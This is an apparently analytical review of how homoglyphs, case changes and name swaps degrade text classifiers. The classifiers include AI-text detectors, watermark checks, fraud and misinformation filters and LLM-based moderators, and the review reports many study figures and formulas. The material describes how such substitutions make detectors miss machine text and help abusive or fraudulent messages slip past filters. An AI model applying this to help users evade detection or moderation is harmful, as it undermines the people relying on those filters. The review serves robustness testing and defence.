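*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a different RoBERTa-based detector and also recorded its average score at each swap rate. A score of 1 means the detector is certain a machine wrote the text, and the classification threshold was 0.5.

| Characters swapped | Swaps per text | Machine texts missed | Average score |
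|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

The losses level off at about 41%. The program had not run out of letters to swap, since the number of swaps per text rose from 60 to 89 between the last two rows. The study does not explain why the losses level off, but its figures suggest two reasons.

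One is that the tokeniser has already split most words into fragments once 20% of characters are swapped. The swap counts imply texts of about 300 characters, or some 50 words, so at 20% the average word contains more than one look-alike letter. Many further swaps therefore fall in words that are already split.

That would explain why the curve flattens, but not why the detector still catches 59% of the texts. The average scores nearly equal the share of texts still detected (0.590 and 59%, for example), as one would expect if almost every text scored close to 0 or 1. The swaps seem to have turned some texts completely from "machine" to "human" while hardly affecting the others. The detector also leaned towards "machine", since at the same threshold it flagged 76.3% of unaltered, human-written research abstracts. It may have labelled many of the garbled texts "machine" too.

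The shape of the curve is more reliable than its exact height. The study reports an AUROC of 1.000 on research abstracts, which means some threshold would separate human from machine abstracts perfectly. That is hard to reconcile with its finding that no threshold worked well. Within the study, though, homoglyphs hurt detection far more than rewording did. The detector missed only 5% of texts that a language model had rewritten three times to sound more human, and 2% of texts translated through French and German and back into English.

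### Which way the errors go

A detector that fails on altered text may label every text human-written or every text machine-written. The first error helps people pass off machine text as their own, and the second leads to false accusations. *SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024) found both errors among seven detectors. It used five datasets, each with 1,000 texts of each kind, and altered both the human and the machine texts.

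They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of machine and human texts that the detector labels correctly, FP is the number of human texts it labels "machine", and FN is the number of machine texts it labels "human". The MCC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to authorship. The average MCC over all detectors and datasets fell from 0.64 on unaltered texts to 0.17 with 5% of characters swapped and 0.01 with 20%. The table gives the results for student essays.

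| Detector | Unaltered | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Label for most texts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguGPT | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Human |
| Binoculars | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Human |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Human |
| Ghostbuster | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.00 | Machine |
| DetectGPT | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.08 | Machine |

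ArguGPT is a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on human and machine-written arguments. To find out why it failed, Creo and Pudasaini removed its last layer, which turns the model's internal vectors into a label. They averaged these vectors for each text, with and without 10% of the characters swapped for look-alikes, and plotted the results in two dimensions. The unaltered texts formed two clusters, one human and one machine-written. The altered texts formed a separate third cluster, with human and machine-written texts mixed together.

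This explains how the detector can fail completely and still give consistent answers. Its last layer learned to draw a boundary between two clusters, and the altered texts lie in a region where it had no training examples. Nearly all of them happen to fall on the "human" side. Wolff and Wolff explain their results similarly, suggesting that the detector had learned what is typical of machine text and labelled everything else human. If they are right, foreign letters can get a text labelled human just by making it unlike the machine texts in the training data, even if it doesn't resemble human writing.

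Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT reach the same label by another route. They use the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens, which people often summarise as perplexity:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. Machine text tends to have low perplexity. The unlikely fragments around a Cyrillic letter raise it, so the text looks human. Creo and Pudasaini also cite the larger number of tokens, but the formula divides by N, so extra tokens raise the perplexity only if they are harder to predict than the average token.

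Wolff and Wolff ranked every possible next word by its probability under a small version of GPT-2 and noted the rank of the word that actually followed. The average rank was 14 in machine texts, 128 in human texts and 371 in machine texts with look-alike characters, so by this measure the altered texts were much less predictable than human writing.

Homoglyphs also hide watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a text generator adds on purpose. In the scheme that Creo and Pudasaini tested, each token determines which "green" tokens the generator should favour next. The detector counts the green tokens, g, among all T tokens and calculates

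z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance. A swapped letter changes the tokens of its own word and also the list that applies to the token after it. The count then drifts back towards γT and z towards zero, as in an ordinary human text. With 5% of characters swapped, the watermark detector's MCC was 0.18.

Ghostbuster and DetectGPT also depend on token probabilities, but their labels shifted in the opposite direction. They labelled more texts human when few characters were swapped, and almost all texts machine-written when many were. A fine-tuned classifier such as ArguGPT and a likelihood-based detector such as DetectGPT can therefore give the same altered essay opposite labels. Creo and Pudasaini do not explain why the labels from Ghostbuster and DetectGPT reverse as swaps increase. For Ghostbuster, part of the reason may be that it feeds the probabilities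 into a trained linear classifier, where an extreme value can raise or lower the score, depending on the weights.

This change of direction can make damage look like an improvement. On news articles, DetectGPT's MCC fell from 0.23 to 0.00 at 5%, rose to 0.34 at 15% and fell again to 0.14 at 20%. Around 15%, the detector was shifting from labelling everything human to labelling everything machine-written, and it happened to label more texts correctly.

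The type of detector also doesn't determine whether look-alike characters make it label texts human or machine-written. Fast-DetectGPT labelled altered texts human in Creo and Pudasaini's tests, but Shill and Nandi's version, which ran on GPT-2, labelled most human texts with homoglyphs machine-written. The underlying language model is one plausible cause, although the two studies also used different texts. An operator therefore has to test the exact configuration in use.

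### Misinformation and fraud

Homoglyphs have changed between a third and nine-tenths of misinformation classifiers' verdicts. *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024* (Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams, 2024) describes an entry to a competition in which teams tried to change classifiers' verdicts while altering the texts as little as possible. The team's program ranked words by their influence on the verdict and put homoglyphs into the most influential ones. For comparison, the team had Mistral, a language model, replace such words with similar ones. The table shows how often each method changed the verdict of a BERT classifier.

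| Task | Average words per text | Homoglyphs | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 misinformation | 27 | 91% | 90% |
| Biased style in news | 605 | 90% | 95% |
| Fact-checking | 38 | 73% | 94% |
| Propaganda | 21 | 47% | 92% |
| Rumours | 253 | 37% | 30% |

The 91% and 37% success rates came from the same model and method, so a success rate on one kind of misinformation is a poor guide to the rate on another. Homoglyphs were no more effective than replacing words, except on rumours and, by one point, COVID-19. Their advantage was that they preserved the text's meaning. The entry came fifth of six teams on the competition's automatic score but second when people judged how well the altered texts kept their meaning.

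In detecting text-message fraud, the type of model made the biggest difference. In *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues trained five classifiers on English and Swahili messages and tested them with three intensities of altered characters. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of fraudulent messages caught with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1.

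| Model | Unaltered | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| CNN+BiLSTM | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

Random Forest and XGBoost, two older methods, classified a message by the words and short phrases it contained. If a look-alike character turns "account" into a string that was not in the training messages, these models cannot use the word at all. Multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa split the altered word into fragments, some of which still carry information. Both were also trained on text in many languages, including some written in Cyrillic.

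The real gap between the two groups is probably wider than the table suggests, because the tests were harder for the last two models. Chiuseni and colleagues altered the three, six or ten tokens these models attended to most, after finding that untargeted changes lowered their F1 scores by less than 3% at every intensity. The changes for the other three models were untargeted.

The altered messages also contained invisible characters and deliberate misspellings, so these results do not isolate the effect of homoglyphs. The test set included only about 71 fraudulent messages, so each one accounts for 1.4 percentage points of the true-positive rate. A test set of this size is enough to show the collapse of the word-based models, but the difference between 0.80 and 0.73 in the last column may be due to a handful of messages.

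### Large language models as classifiers

An operator can also prompt a large language model to classify a text without training it for the task. Such models are more likely to recognise the original word. According to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, most popular models recognise homoglyphs in exam questions as the original characters, but they still fail on some look-alikes. Google's Gemini, for example, could not identify one look-alike of the digit 7 that people could read easily.

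The largest test of such models as classifiers is in Chinese. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort online comments as hostile, abusive, benign or dependent on context. They altered characters either by splitting them into their parts, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口, or by building them from similar shapes in other scripts, such as the Japanese カロ. Two people who saw the altered characters without context identified 99% of them correctly.

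Across 176,916 pairs of original and altered inputs, accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points. The models missed harmful comments more often (up 6.1 points) and wrongly flagged other comments more often (up 4.7 points), whereas most of the AI-text detectors shifted towards one label.

More individual verdicts changed than the five-point fall in accuracy suggests. The alteration made 24.3% of the originally correct answers wrong. The models began at about 65% accuracy on a smaller, balanced subset. If that holds for the whole test, they lost about 16 points on comments they had previously got right and gained about 11 points on comments they had got wrong. Some of these reversals probably involve borderline comments, since the people who labelled the data often disagreed before settling on a common answer.

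Warning the models about disguised characters helped only slightly. On the balanced subset, the share of correct answers that stayed correct after letters were replaced with look-alikes from other scripts rose from 76.2% to 77.6%. Misreading the text explained only some of the errors. Wang and colleagues asked each model to write down what it saw and what the message meant before classifying it. In 26.5% to 38.9% of cases, depending on how strictly they compared the transcriptions, a model got both right and then chose the wrong category. The models often misjudged unaltered comments too, so many of those errors would have happened anyway.

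An older test of ChatGPT found a larger loss. In *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024) asked it whether reviews were positive, neutral or negative, then replaced the letters of an important word with look-alikes. Its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 65.4% on Amazon product reviews and from 80.7% to 74.2% on sentences from film reviews. Replacing a word with a synonym reduced accuracy further, to 57.8% on the product reviews and 38.7% on the film review sentences. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the system is fairly robust, which understates the 24-point loss that look-alikes caused on Amazon reviews.

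ChatGPT's accuracy on the unaltered Amazon reviews was also slightly lower than that of a program that always answered "positive", because about 90% of the reviews were positive. The study describes 1,101 film-review sentences, but no whole number of correct answers out of 1,101 gives the reported accuracy of 74.19%. The film-review figures before and after the look-alike characters were added match 25 and 23 correct answers out of 31, so the loss of accuracy may come from only two sentences.

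None of these studies tests a small fine-tuned classifier and a large language model on the same altered texts, so the two can only be compared indirectly. Moderation performance fell by five points while ArguGPT's collapsed, but the tasks differ as much as the models do. A moderation model can still judge a text if it works out the original word. A detector of AI-generated text relies on statistical traces of how the text was written, which homoglyphs disturb even if the meaning remains clear. The multilingual models in the fraud study were small by current standards but kept most of their performance, which suggests that size is not the only explanation.

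### What predicts a large loss

The tokeniser matters most when a model depends on whole words, as the results for fraudulent messages show. It explains less of the variation among models that use fragments of words. OpenAI's detector, ArguGPT and the detector in the 2026 series all use RoBERTa's tokeniser, but their results differ widely. OpenAI's detector missed 86% of machine texts after 1.5% of the characters had changed. With 5% changed, ArguGPT could no longer tell human from machine text, while the detector in the 2026 series missed only 13% of machine texts. Their training and the texts they had to classify must account for much of that difference.

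Accuracy falls fastest while the share of swapped letters is still small, because one swap can alter a whole word. In an example from Creo and Pudasaini, swapping 10% of the characters changed 70% of the tokenisation. Once 10% or 15% of characters had been swapped, most of the detectors were already so inaccurate that further swaps could make them only slightly worse.

When a few words decide the label, accuracy depends on which words contain the swaps. Wang and colleagues marked the words that each label depended on, such as an insult or the name of a group. Altering only those words lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, altering only the rest lowered it by 2.1 points, and altering both lowered it by 8.5 points. The two parts contained similar numbers of replaceable characters. In the rumour texts of Roadhouse and colleagues, "breaking" was one of the words that decided the label. *Fact-Saboteurs*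 (2022), a study of systems that check claims against evidence, used a program to place homoglyphs and invisible characters to mislead a BERT classifier, and the program often placed them in names and main verbs.

Detectors of AI-generated text may not rely on such key words. In the 2026 study, a program tried to lower the RoBERTa detector's score by replacing one word at a time, but for 49 of 50 texts it found no replacement worth making. The evidence seems to have been spread over the whole text. For a classifier of this kind, how many words are altered should matter more than which ones.

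The evidence on whether longer texts are harder to attack is inconsistent. Roadhouse and colleagues suggest that they are, because they need more changes, but in their own results the longest texts, at 605 words, were among the easiest to attack, and the shortest, at 21 words, were among the hardest. Ouyang and colleagues also describe longer texts as more robust, but homoglyphs did more harm to their longer Amazon reviews than to their short film-review sentences.

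Part of the confusion comes from how researchers count the changes. Five swaps are a large change to a sentence but a negligible one to an essay, so a fixed number of swaps favours long texts. A fixed percentage removes that advantage, because the number of swaps grows with the length of the text. Changing 1.5% of a 2,000-character text means 30 swaps, as many as changing 10% of a 300-character text. Reporting both the percentage of characters changed and the average number of swaps lets readers compare results across texts of different lengths.

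## What changes of letter case do to accuracy

Changing the case of letters usually lowers a classifier's accuracy less than replacing them with look-alike characters does. A developer can prevent the loss completely by using an uncased model, but that model cannot use any information the capitals carried.

### Why capitals break up words

The tokeniser of a cased model builds its vocabulary from frequent strings, and few words are frequent in capitals. Powalski and Stanisławek (2020), in *UniCase*, show that RoBERTa's tokeniser keeps "acknowledgement" whole, but splits "Acknowledgement" into three tokens ("A", "cknowled" and "gement") and "ACKNOWLEDGEMENT" into six ("AC", "KN", "OW", "LED", "G" and "EMENT"). The common word "other" stays whole in all three forms, but takes up three vocabulary entries. Capitals therefore do the most damage to longer and rarer words, which tend to be the best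 clues to a text's subject.

An uncased model avoids this by lower-casing text first, so changes of case never alter its score for ordinary English text. A few letters in other languages are exceptions. German "groß" ("big") becomes "GROSS" in capitals, which lower-casing turns into "gross". Turkish "ısı" ("heat") becomes "ISI", which the standard rules turn into "isi".

### Whole texts in capitals

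Powalski and Stanisławek wanted a model that keeps the information in capitals without having to learn each word three times. Their model, UniCase, adds together one vector for the word and another for its case:

vector("PARCEL") = vector("parcel") + vector(all capitals)

Whatever UniCase learns about "parcel" also applies to "PARCEL". UniCase and a version of RoBERTa were trained on the same 330 gigabytes of English text and compared on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Both were tested on the original texts, lower-cased copies and copies in capitals. The table gives the averages and RoBERTa's scores on four of the tasks.

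| Task | Original | Lower case | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 57.92 | 55.08 | 39.24 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 69.31 | 67.87 | 62.82 |
| Is the film review favourable? | 94.04 | 94.15 | 89.11 |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? | 88.14 | 88.14 | 86.90 |
| Average of all eight, RoBERTa | 82.87 | 82.31 | 77.19 |
| Average of all eight, UniCase | 83.29 | 82.80 | 83.07 |

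Capitals lowered RoBERTa's average by 5.7 points and UniCase's by only 0.2. RoBERTa's loss ranged from about one point for matching questions to almost 19 for judging grammar. GLUE normally scores the grammar task with the Matthews correlation coefficient, so its fall is not directly comparable with the others.

These figures probably understate how much accuracy a classifier in use loses when it receives a message in capitals. Powalski and Stanisławek converted both the training and test texts, so RoBERTa had already been trained on each task in capitals and still did worse. They suggest two causes: words were split into fragments, and capitals were scarce in the text used to pretrain the model. The experiment cannot separate these causes because UniCase's shared vectors solve both problems at once.

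UniCase should help less with random case, because its tokeniser is designed to split words where the case changes. "pArCeL" would still be split into pieces. The study did not test text with random case.

### One altered word

Moradi and Samwald applied their case changes to one word in each test text and left the training texts unaltered. The table shows F1 scores for sorting questions by type, and accuracy for judging film reviews.

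| Model | Questions, original | Questions, altered | Reviews, original | Reviews, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (cased) | 90.4 | 78.3 | 92.2 | 76.7 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 78.9 | 94.0 | 78.3 |
| XLNet | 92.0 | 77.4 | 93.1 | 78.9 |
| ELMo | 84.8 | 80.8 | 87.6 | 79.1 |

The change of case harmed BERT almost as much as a typing error did. Inserting a wrong letter into one word of each question lowered BERT's score to 77.4. ELMo, an older model, builds the vector for each word from its characters, so capitals do not break its words into unfamiliar tokens. It was the weakest model on both tasks before the change of case and the best afterwards.

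Losses this large are hard to believe, at least for the reviews. RoBERTa lost 15.7 points when one word per review changed case, whereas Powalski and Stanisławek's version lost 4.9 points on film reviews written entirely in capitals. Training on capitals may explain part of the difference, but a single word seldom decides whether a review is favourable. The study also describes the reviews as having five labels, although accuracy above 92% is more typical of the two-label version of the dataset. The results are better evidence that unexpected capitals affect cased models than of how much accuracy an operator would lose.

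### Random case and AI-text detectors

Randomly changing letter case also makes detectors of AI-generated text miss more machine-written documents. Shill and Nandi included such changes in their two-sided test and set each threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. The table shows six of their nine detectors. Lastde treats the probabilities of successive tokens as a time series.

| Detector | Machine texts caught, unaltered | Machine texts caught, altered | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, both classes altered |
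|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 67% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-Neo | 69% | 52% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-2 XL | 58% | 40% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-2 | 38% | 15% | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Lastde | 41% | 16% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 11% | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Binoculars lost the smallest share of its detections, about a tenth. Lastde and Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 lost the most, about three-fifths each. Fast-DetectGPT lost a smaller share when it used a larger language model: 61% with GPT-2 (124 million parameters), 31% with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and 25% with GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). This may be because the larger models were trained on more oddly capitalised text, but the study does not test this.

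The seven-point loss for Binoculars is uncertain. Paraphrasing caused a similar loss of six points for the same detector, and Shill and Nandi's 95% interval for that loss ran from about one point to 13.

None of the nine detectors flagged more than about 1% of the altered human texts. When both human and machine texts had changed case, most detectors still ranked machine texts above human ones almost as well as before (last two columns of the table). The scores of both classes had moved towards "human", which helps to explain why so few human texts were flagged and why fewer machine texts reached the fixed threshold. Only Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-2 became significantly worse at telling the classes apart.

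The case changes were also fairly light. Shill and Nandi compared the three-character sequences in each altered text with those in its original, using a scale on which 1 means identical. The score was 0.948 for case changes and 0.118 for homoglyphs. Heavier case changes might therefore reduce accuracy more than the table shows.

Shill and Nandi's cleaning program, which removes invisible characters and converts homoglyphs, restored none of the texts with altered case because it does not change capitals. Lower-casing every text would make each altered text identical to its lower-cased original, but it would also change unaltered texts, so detectors that rely on token probabilities would have to score unusual, uncapitalised prose. An operator who tried this would need to set a new threshold on lower-cased human texts and check how many machine texts the detector still caught. Shill and Nandi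 did not test this defence.

### Capitals as emphasis in large language models

A large language model can also treat capitals as a sign of importance. To process a token, the model combines information from other tokens, giving each an attention weight. The weights add up to 1, so extra weight on one word leaves less for the rest.

In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) measured models' attention weights while the models answered questions. They used a program to change the case of the correct answer, the surrounding text, or both. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correct answer's share of attention rose by 2.06 percentage points when it alone was in capitals and by 2.77 points when its letters alternated between upper and lower case.

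More attention did not always improve accuracy. The same model's accuracy rose by 1.85 points when the correct answer was in capitals and everything else was in lower case, but fell by up to 2.88 points with alternating capitals. For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest drop with alternating capitals was almost 14 points. Alternating capitals seem to draw the model's attention to a word while making the word harder for it to understand.

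The gains from full capitals are less convincing. Llama's accuracy on one multiple-choice test rose from 29.59% to 44.39%, but the program had capitalised the correct answer every time, so a model could have improved by choosing the option that stood out. Dillitzer and colleagues deliberately used the known answers to control exactly which words changed, and they do not present capitals as a way to improve performance.

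They also argue that tokenisation does not cause the effect, because the effect appeared with three types of tokeniser. That argument is weak, since all three types are trained mostly on normally capitalised text and are likely to split "aNsWeR" into pieces.

The accuracy of two models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, typically changed by less than half a point. This is encouraging for operators who use such models to moderate comments, but the tests covered question answering, not classification. A moderation test would also have to check whether capitalising the harmless words in an abusive message makes a model miss the abuse.

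### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model has no subword vocabulary, so capitals cannot split a word into more pieces. Both "parcel" and "PARCEL" are six bytes long. The bytes differ, so the model still has to learn that 61 and 41, the hexadecimal codes for "a" and "A", usually mean the same thing, but it can learn this once for each letter and apply it to every word.

The disadvantage of byte-level models is that they need more computation, because a text contains several times as many bytes as subword tokens. *Going Deeper With Memories* (Khadangi, 2026) reports that ByT5, an early byte-level model from 2022, handled character noise well. Later designs, such as the Byte Latent Transformer of 2025, group bytes into longer units inside the model to save computation. Khadangi's model, DeepMem, shortens the sequence in stages while keeping a separate exact record of every byte.

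Khadangi trained DeepMem and four other byte-level models, each with about 100 million parameters, and tested them on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible of four endings for a short passage. HellaSwag is also not a text-classification task in the usual sense. Full capitals lowered accuracy by at most half a point, and random case lowered it by 1.1 to 1.4 points.

Those losses look small only because the models were weak to begin with. They scored between 28.6% and 30.3% on unaltered passages, where guessing would score 25%, so random case removed between a fifth and two-fifths of their margin above chance. Full capitals did less harm, which would be expected if the models had learned to connect each capital with its lowercase form. The study did not include a subword model of the same size, so it does not show how much of this resistance comes from reading bytes.

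### What lower-casing costs

Lower-casing has long been a routine step in preparing text for classification. Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024), in *The Text Classification Pipeline*, list it among the methods that merge similar words and so reduce sparsity, the problem of having too few examples of each word. If a training set contains "Refund" four times, "refund" ten times and "REFUND" once, lower-casing gives the classifier 15 examples of one word. Siino and colleagues also warn that such preparation can delete useful information.

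The most obvious losses from lower-casing are in names and acronyms, as the example of "US" and "us" showed. A model can often work out the meaning from the surrounding words, but a short message may have too few. German loses more than English because it capitalises all nouns, so lower-casing merges "Essen" ("food") with "essen" ("to eat").

Lowercasing also removes emphasis. In an example from Siino and colleagues, "You Rock! YEAH!" becomes "you rock! yeah!", which is still friendly but less enthusiastic. The difference can matter more to a moderator, because "Where are you" is an ordinary question, while "WHERE ARE YOU" sent ten times in an hour may be part of a campaign of harassment.

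In the available measurements, lower-casing text reduces accuracy only slightly. It lowered RoBERTa's GLUE average by 0.56 points in Powalski and Stanisławek's experiment, and most of the drop came from worse performance at judging grammar and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The film reviews in GLUE were already in lower case, so the 0.11-point difference between their scores with and without lower-casing can only reflect chance variation between training runs.

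Letter case had even less effect in a study of writing style. In *Oldies but Goldies*, Lupşa, Avram and Lupşa (2025) trained six kinds of classifier to identify which of ten authors had written a Romanian text. The classifiers counted character n-grams (sequences of two to five characters) in about 400 texts. The researchers prepared the whole collection once with its original capitals and once in lower case. The largest difference in average accuracy per author was 3.1 percentage points, in favour of lower case, and most differences were below two points.

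The best classifier, a small neural network, did slightly better with lower case at some sequence lengths and slightly worse at others. In 15 further runs on one split of the texts, its accuracy averaged 97.4% with the original capitals and 96.2% without them. Accuracy varied by about two points when only the random seed changed, so Lupşa and colleagues reasonably conclude that case made no significant difference.

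Lupşa and colleagues never trained a classifier on one version of the texts and tested it on the other, so their result does not show that character n-grams resist changes of case. A classifier trained on ordinary text would recognise almost nothing in a copy written in capitals, because "parcel" and "PARCEL" have no letter sequence in common. The texts were also mostly stories, novels and articles, in which capitals largely follow the rules of spelling. Capitals may reveal more about who wrote a text message. None of these measurements covers abuse or threats, where discarding capitals could reduce accuracy the most.

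### Choosing a model

An uncased model is the sensible default for English when the label depends on what the words mean, as in sorting enquiries by topic or judging product reviews. It needs no extra training to handle capitals, and the measured loss of accuracy from lower-casing on such tasks is small.

Sometimes the best available model exists only in a cased form, as with RoBERTa. The developer can then lower-case the input, but should also lower-case the training texts so that the two match, and set the threshold afterwards.

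A cased model is the better choice when capital letters help with the task. Finding personal names in documents is the clearest example, and detecting threats may be another. A developer who chooses a cased model should test it on text in full capitals, lower case and random case, and consider adding copies of the training texts with altered case to the training data.

A classifier can also use capital letters as evidence while reading "REFUND" and "refund" as the same word. A program can record the share of capital letters before lower-casing a message and give the classifier that number alongside the text. Some translation systems instead insert a marker before each capitalised word and then lower-case it. An evader can still manipulate the number or the markers, so the developer has to include changes of case in the tests.

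The scripts used for Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Hindi and Thai have no capital letters, so a case test on text in these languages would change only the words in Latin letters, such as brand names and web addresses.

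## What replacing names does to accuracy

Replacing names usually lowers a text classifier's overall accuracy by only one or two percentage points. It can still change many individual predictions, because classifiers learn to associate particular people, places and organisations with particular labels.

### What each kind of replacement tests

The table applies deletion, typed placeholders, invented substitutes and swaps between real people's names to "Katy Perry thanked Rihanna."

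| Method | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | thanked. | Whether the classifier copes with no trace of the people and with broken grammar |
| Typed placeholder | PERSON_1 thanked PERSON_2. | Whether it can do without identities and handle an artificial word |
| Invented substitute | Laura Finch thanked Nadia. | Whether it needs to know the people, in an otherwise natural sentence |
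| Swap between real names | Taylor Swift thanked Adele. | Whether the verdict depends on which real person the text names |

The numbers in the placeholders distinguish the two women, which matters in longer texts. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compares several anonymisation methods on three question-answering tests, using GPT-4o mini. The model did much better with numbered placeholders than with one "[REDACTED]" marker for everything. Telling it that the text was anonymised made no clear difference.

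A classifier can work equally well on anonymised and raw texts and still treat two singers differently. Training it on anonymised texts and testing it on raw ones, or the reverse, therefore does not measure whether its verdict depends on who is named.

### Measuring whether the verdict depends on the name

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, proposed a test that needs no labelled data. It starts from real comments that contain a pronoun such as "he" or "she". A program replaces one pronoun in each comment with every name on a list in turn, and the classifier scores every version. If f(x) is the score of the original comment x, and f(xₙ) is its score with the name n, the main measures are:

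Score sensitivity of name n = average over comments of [f(xₙ) − f(x)]

Score deviation = average over comments of [standard deviation of f(xₙ) across names]

Score range = average over comments of [highest f(xₙ) − lowest f(xₙ)]

Sensitivity shows whether one name pushes scores up or down. Deviation and range show how much the scores vary between names. The range depends only on the two most extreme names for each comment, so it tends to grow as the list of names gets longer. Developers should therefore compare ranges only between tests that use the same names.

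Prabhakaran and colleagues give the scores of a toxicity model (from 0 to 1) and a sentiment model (from −1 to +1) for one sentence, using each of four singers' names in turn. The last column adds a toxicity threshold of 0.75, above which a moderator's system would remove the comment.

| Sentence | Toxicity | Sentiment | Removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I hate Justin Timberlake. | 0.90 | −0.30 | Yes |
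| I hate Katy Perry. | 0.80 | −0.10 | Yes |
| I hate Taylor Swift. | 0.74 | −0.40 | No |
| I hate Rihanna. | 0.69 | −0.60 | No |

The toxicity range for this sentence is 0.90 − 0.69 = 0.21. The mean score is 0.78, so the standard deviation is √[(0.12² + 0.02² + 0.04² + 0.09²) ÷ 4], or about 0.08. The system would remove all four comments with a threshold of 0.5 and none with a threshold of 0.95, so the differences in score would not affect any verdict at either threshold. The two models also rank the names differently. The sentence about Rihanna has the lowest toxicity of the four but the most negative sentiment.

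The full test used 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and a list of controversial public figures. The toxicity model had an average range of 0.10 to 0.12 and a deviation of about 0.02, while the sentiment model had a range of 0.36 to 0.42 and a deviation of 0.07 to 0.08. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the sentiment model was much more sensitive to names, but its scale is twice as wide. As a share of the scale, the ranges are 10–12% for toxicity and 18–21% for sentiment, which is less than a twofold difference. The researchers chose controversial people because classifiers were more likely to have learned associations with them, so ordinary names would probably have produced smaller ranges.

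On Reddit comments, single names shifted the average toxicity score by between about −0.02 and just over +0.03. To see how many verdicts changed, the researchers compared A, the set of comments flagged in their original form, with B, the set flagged after a name had replaced the pronoun:

Label distance = 1 − (comments in both A and B) ÷ (comments in A or B)

Averaged over the names, this distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. The paper concludes from this that roughly 10–40% of the comments labelled toxic could change their label, which is somewhat too high. If the classifier flags 100 comments before the change and 100 after it, with 80 in common, the distance is 1 − 80/120 = 0.33, although only 20% of the flagged comments have lost their flag. The test also compares a pronoun with a name, so part of the change may come from mentioning any name at all.

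### Names in large language models

The training data of large language models contain a great deal about public figures, which gives names more scope to influence a verdict. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences. Seven models then judged whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the politician. Testing in six languages produced nearly 25 million verdicts. The researchers measured inconsistency by entropy:

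Inconsistency = (1/m) × Σ H(Yᵢ), with H(Yᵢ) = −Σ p log p

Here m is the number of sentences, and p is the share of names for which the model gives sentence i a particular label. If the label is the same for every name, H is 0. With base-2 logarithms, H is 1 if the label is "positive" for half the names and "neutral" for the other half, and about 0.08 if the split is 99 to 1.

All 42 combinations of model and language gave inconsistent verdicts. The models tended to rate the same sentence more favourably when it named a left-wing or centrist politician than a far-right one. Larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones from the same family. Replacing each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country made the verdicts more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. Women's names still received slightly higher ratings than men's, and Russian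 and other non-Western names still received lower ones.

The researchers had excluded any sentence in which another politician's name would be misleading, which favoured this repair. Political commentary often depends on who did something, and invented names might do more harm when it does.

Newer models are also sensitive to such changes. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) changed the group that a hateful sentence attacked, rather than a personal name. The four models it tested all had a balanced accuracy of at least 95% on a standard set of test sentences (balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on harmless ones). Changing only the group still reversed verdicts on 10.5% of the hateful sentence templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is compatible with no effect.

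*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests whether models detect hostility behind polite words. The researchers renamed the characters in 508 multiple-choice questions but kept their ranks, relationships and dialogue. A base model and three larger ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, lost 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points of accuracy. The study's own trained model kept its overall accuracy.

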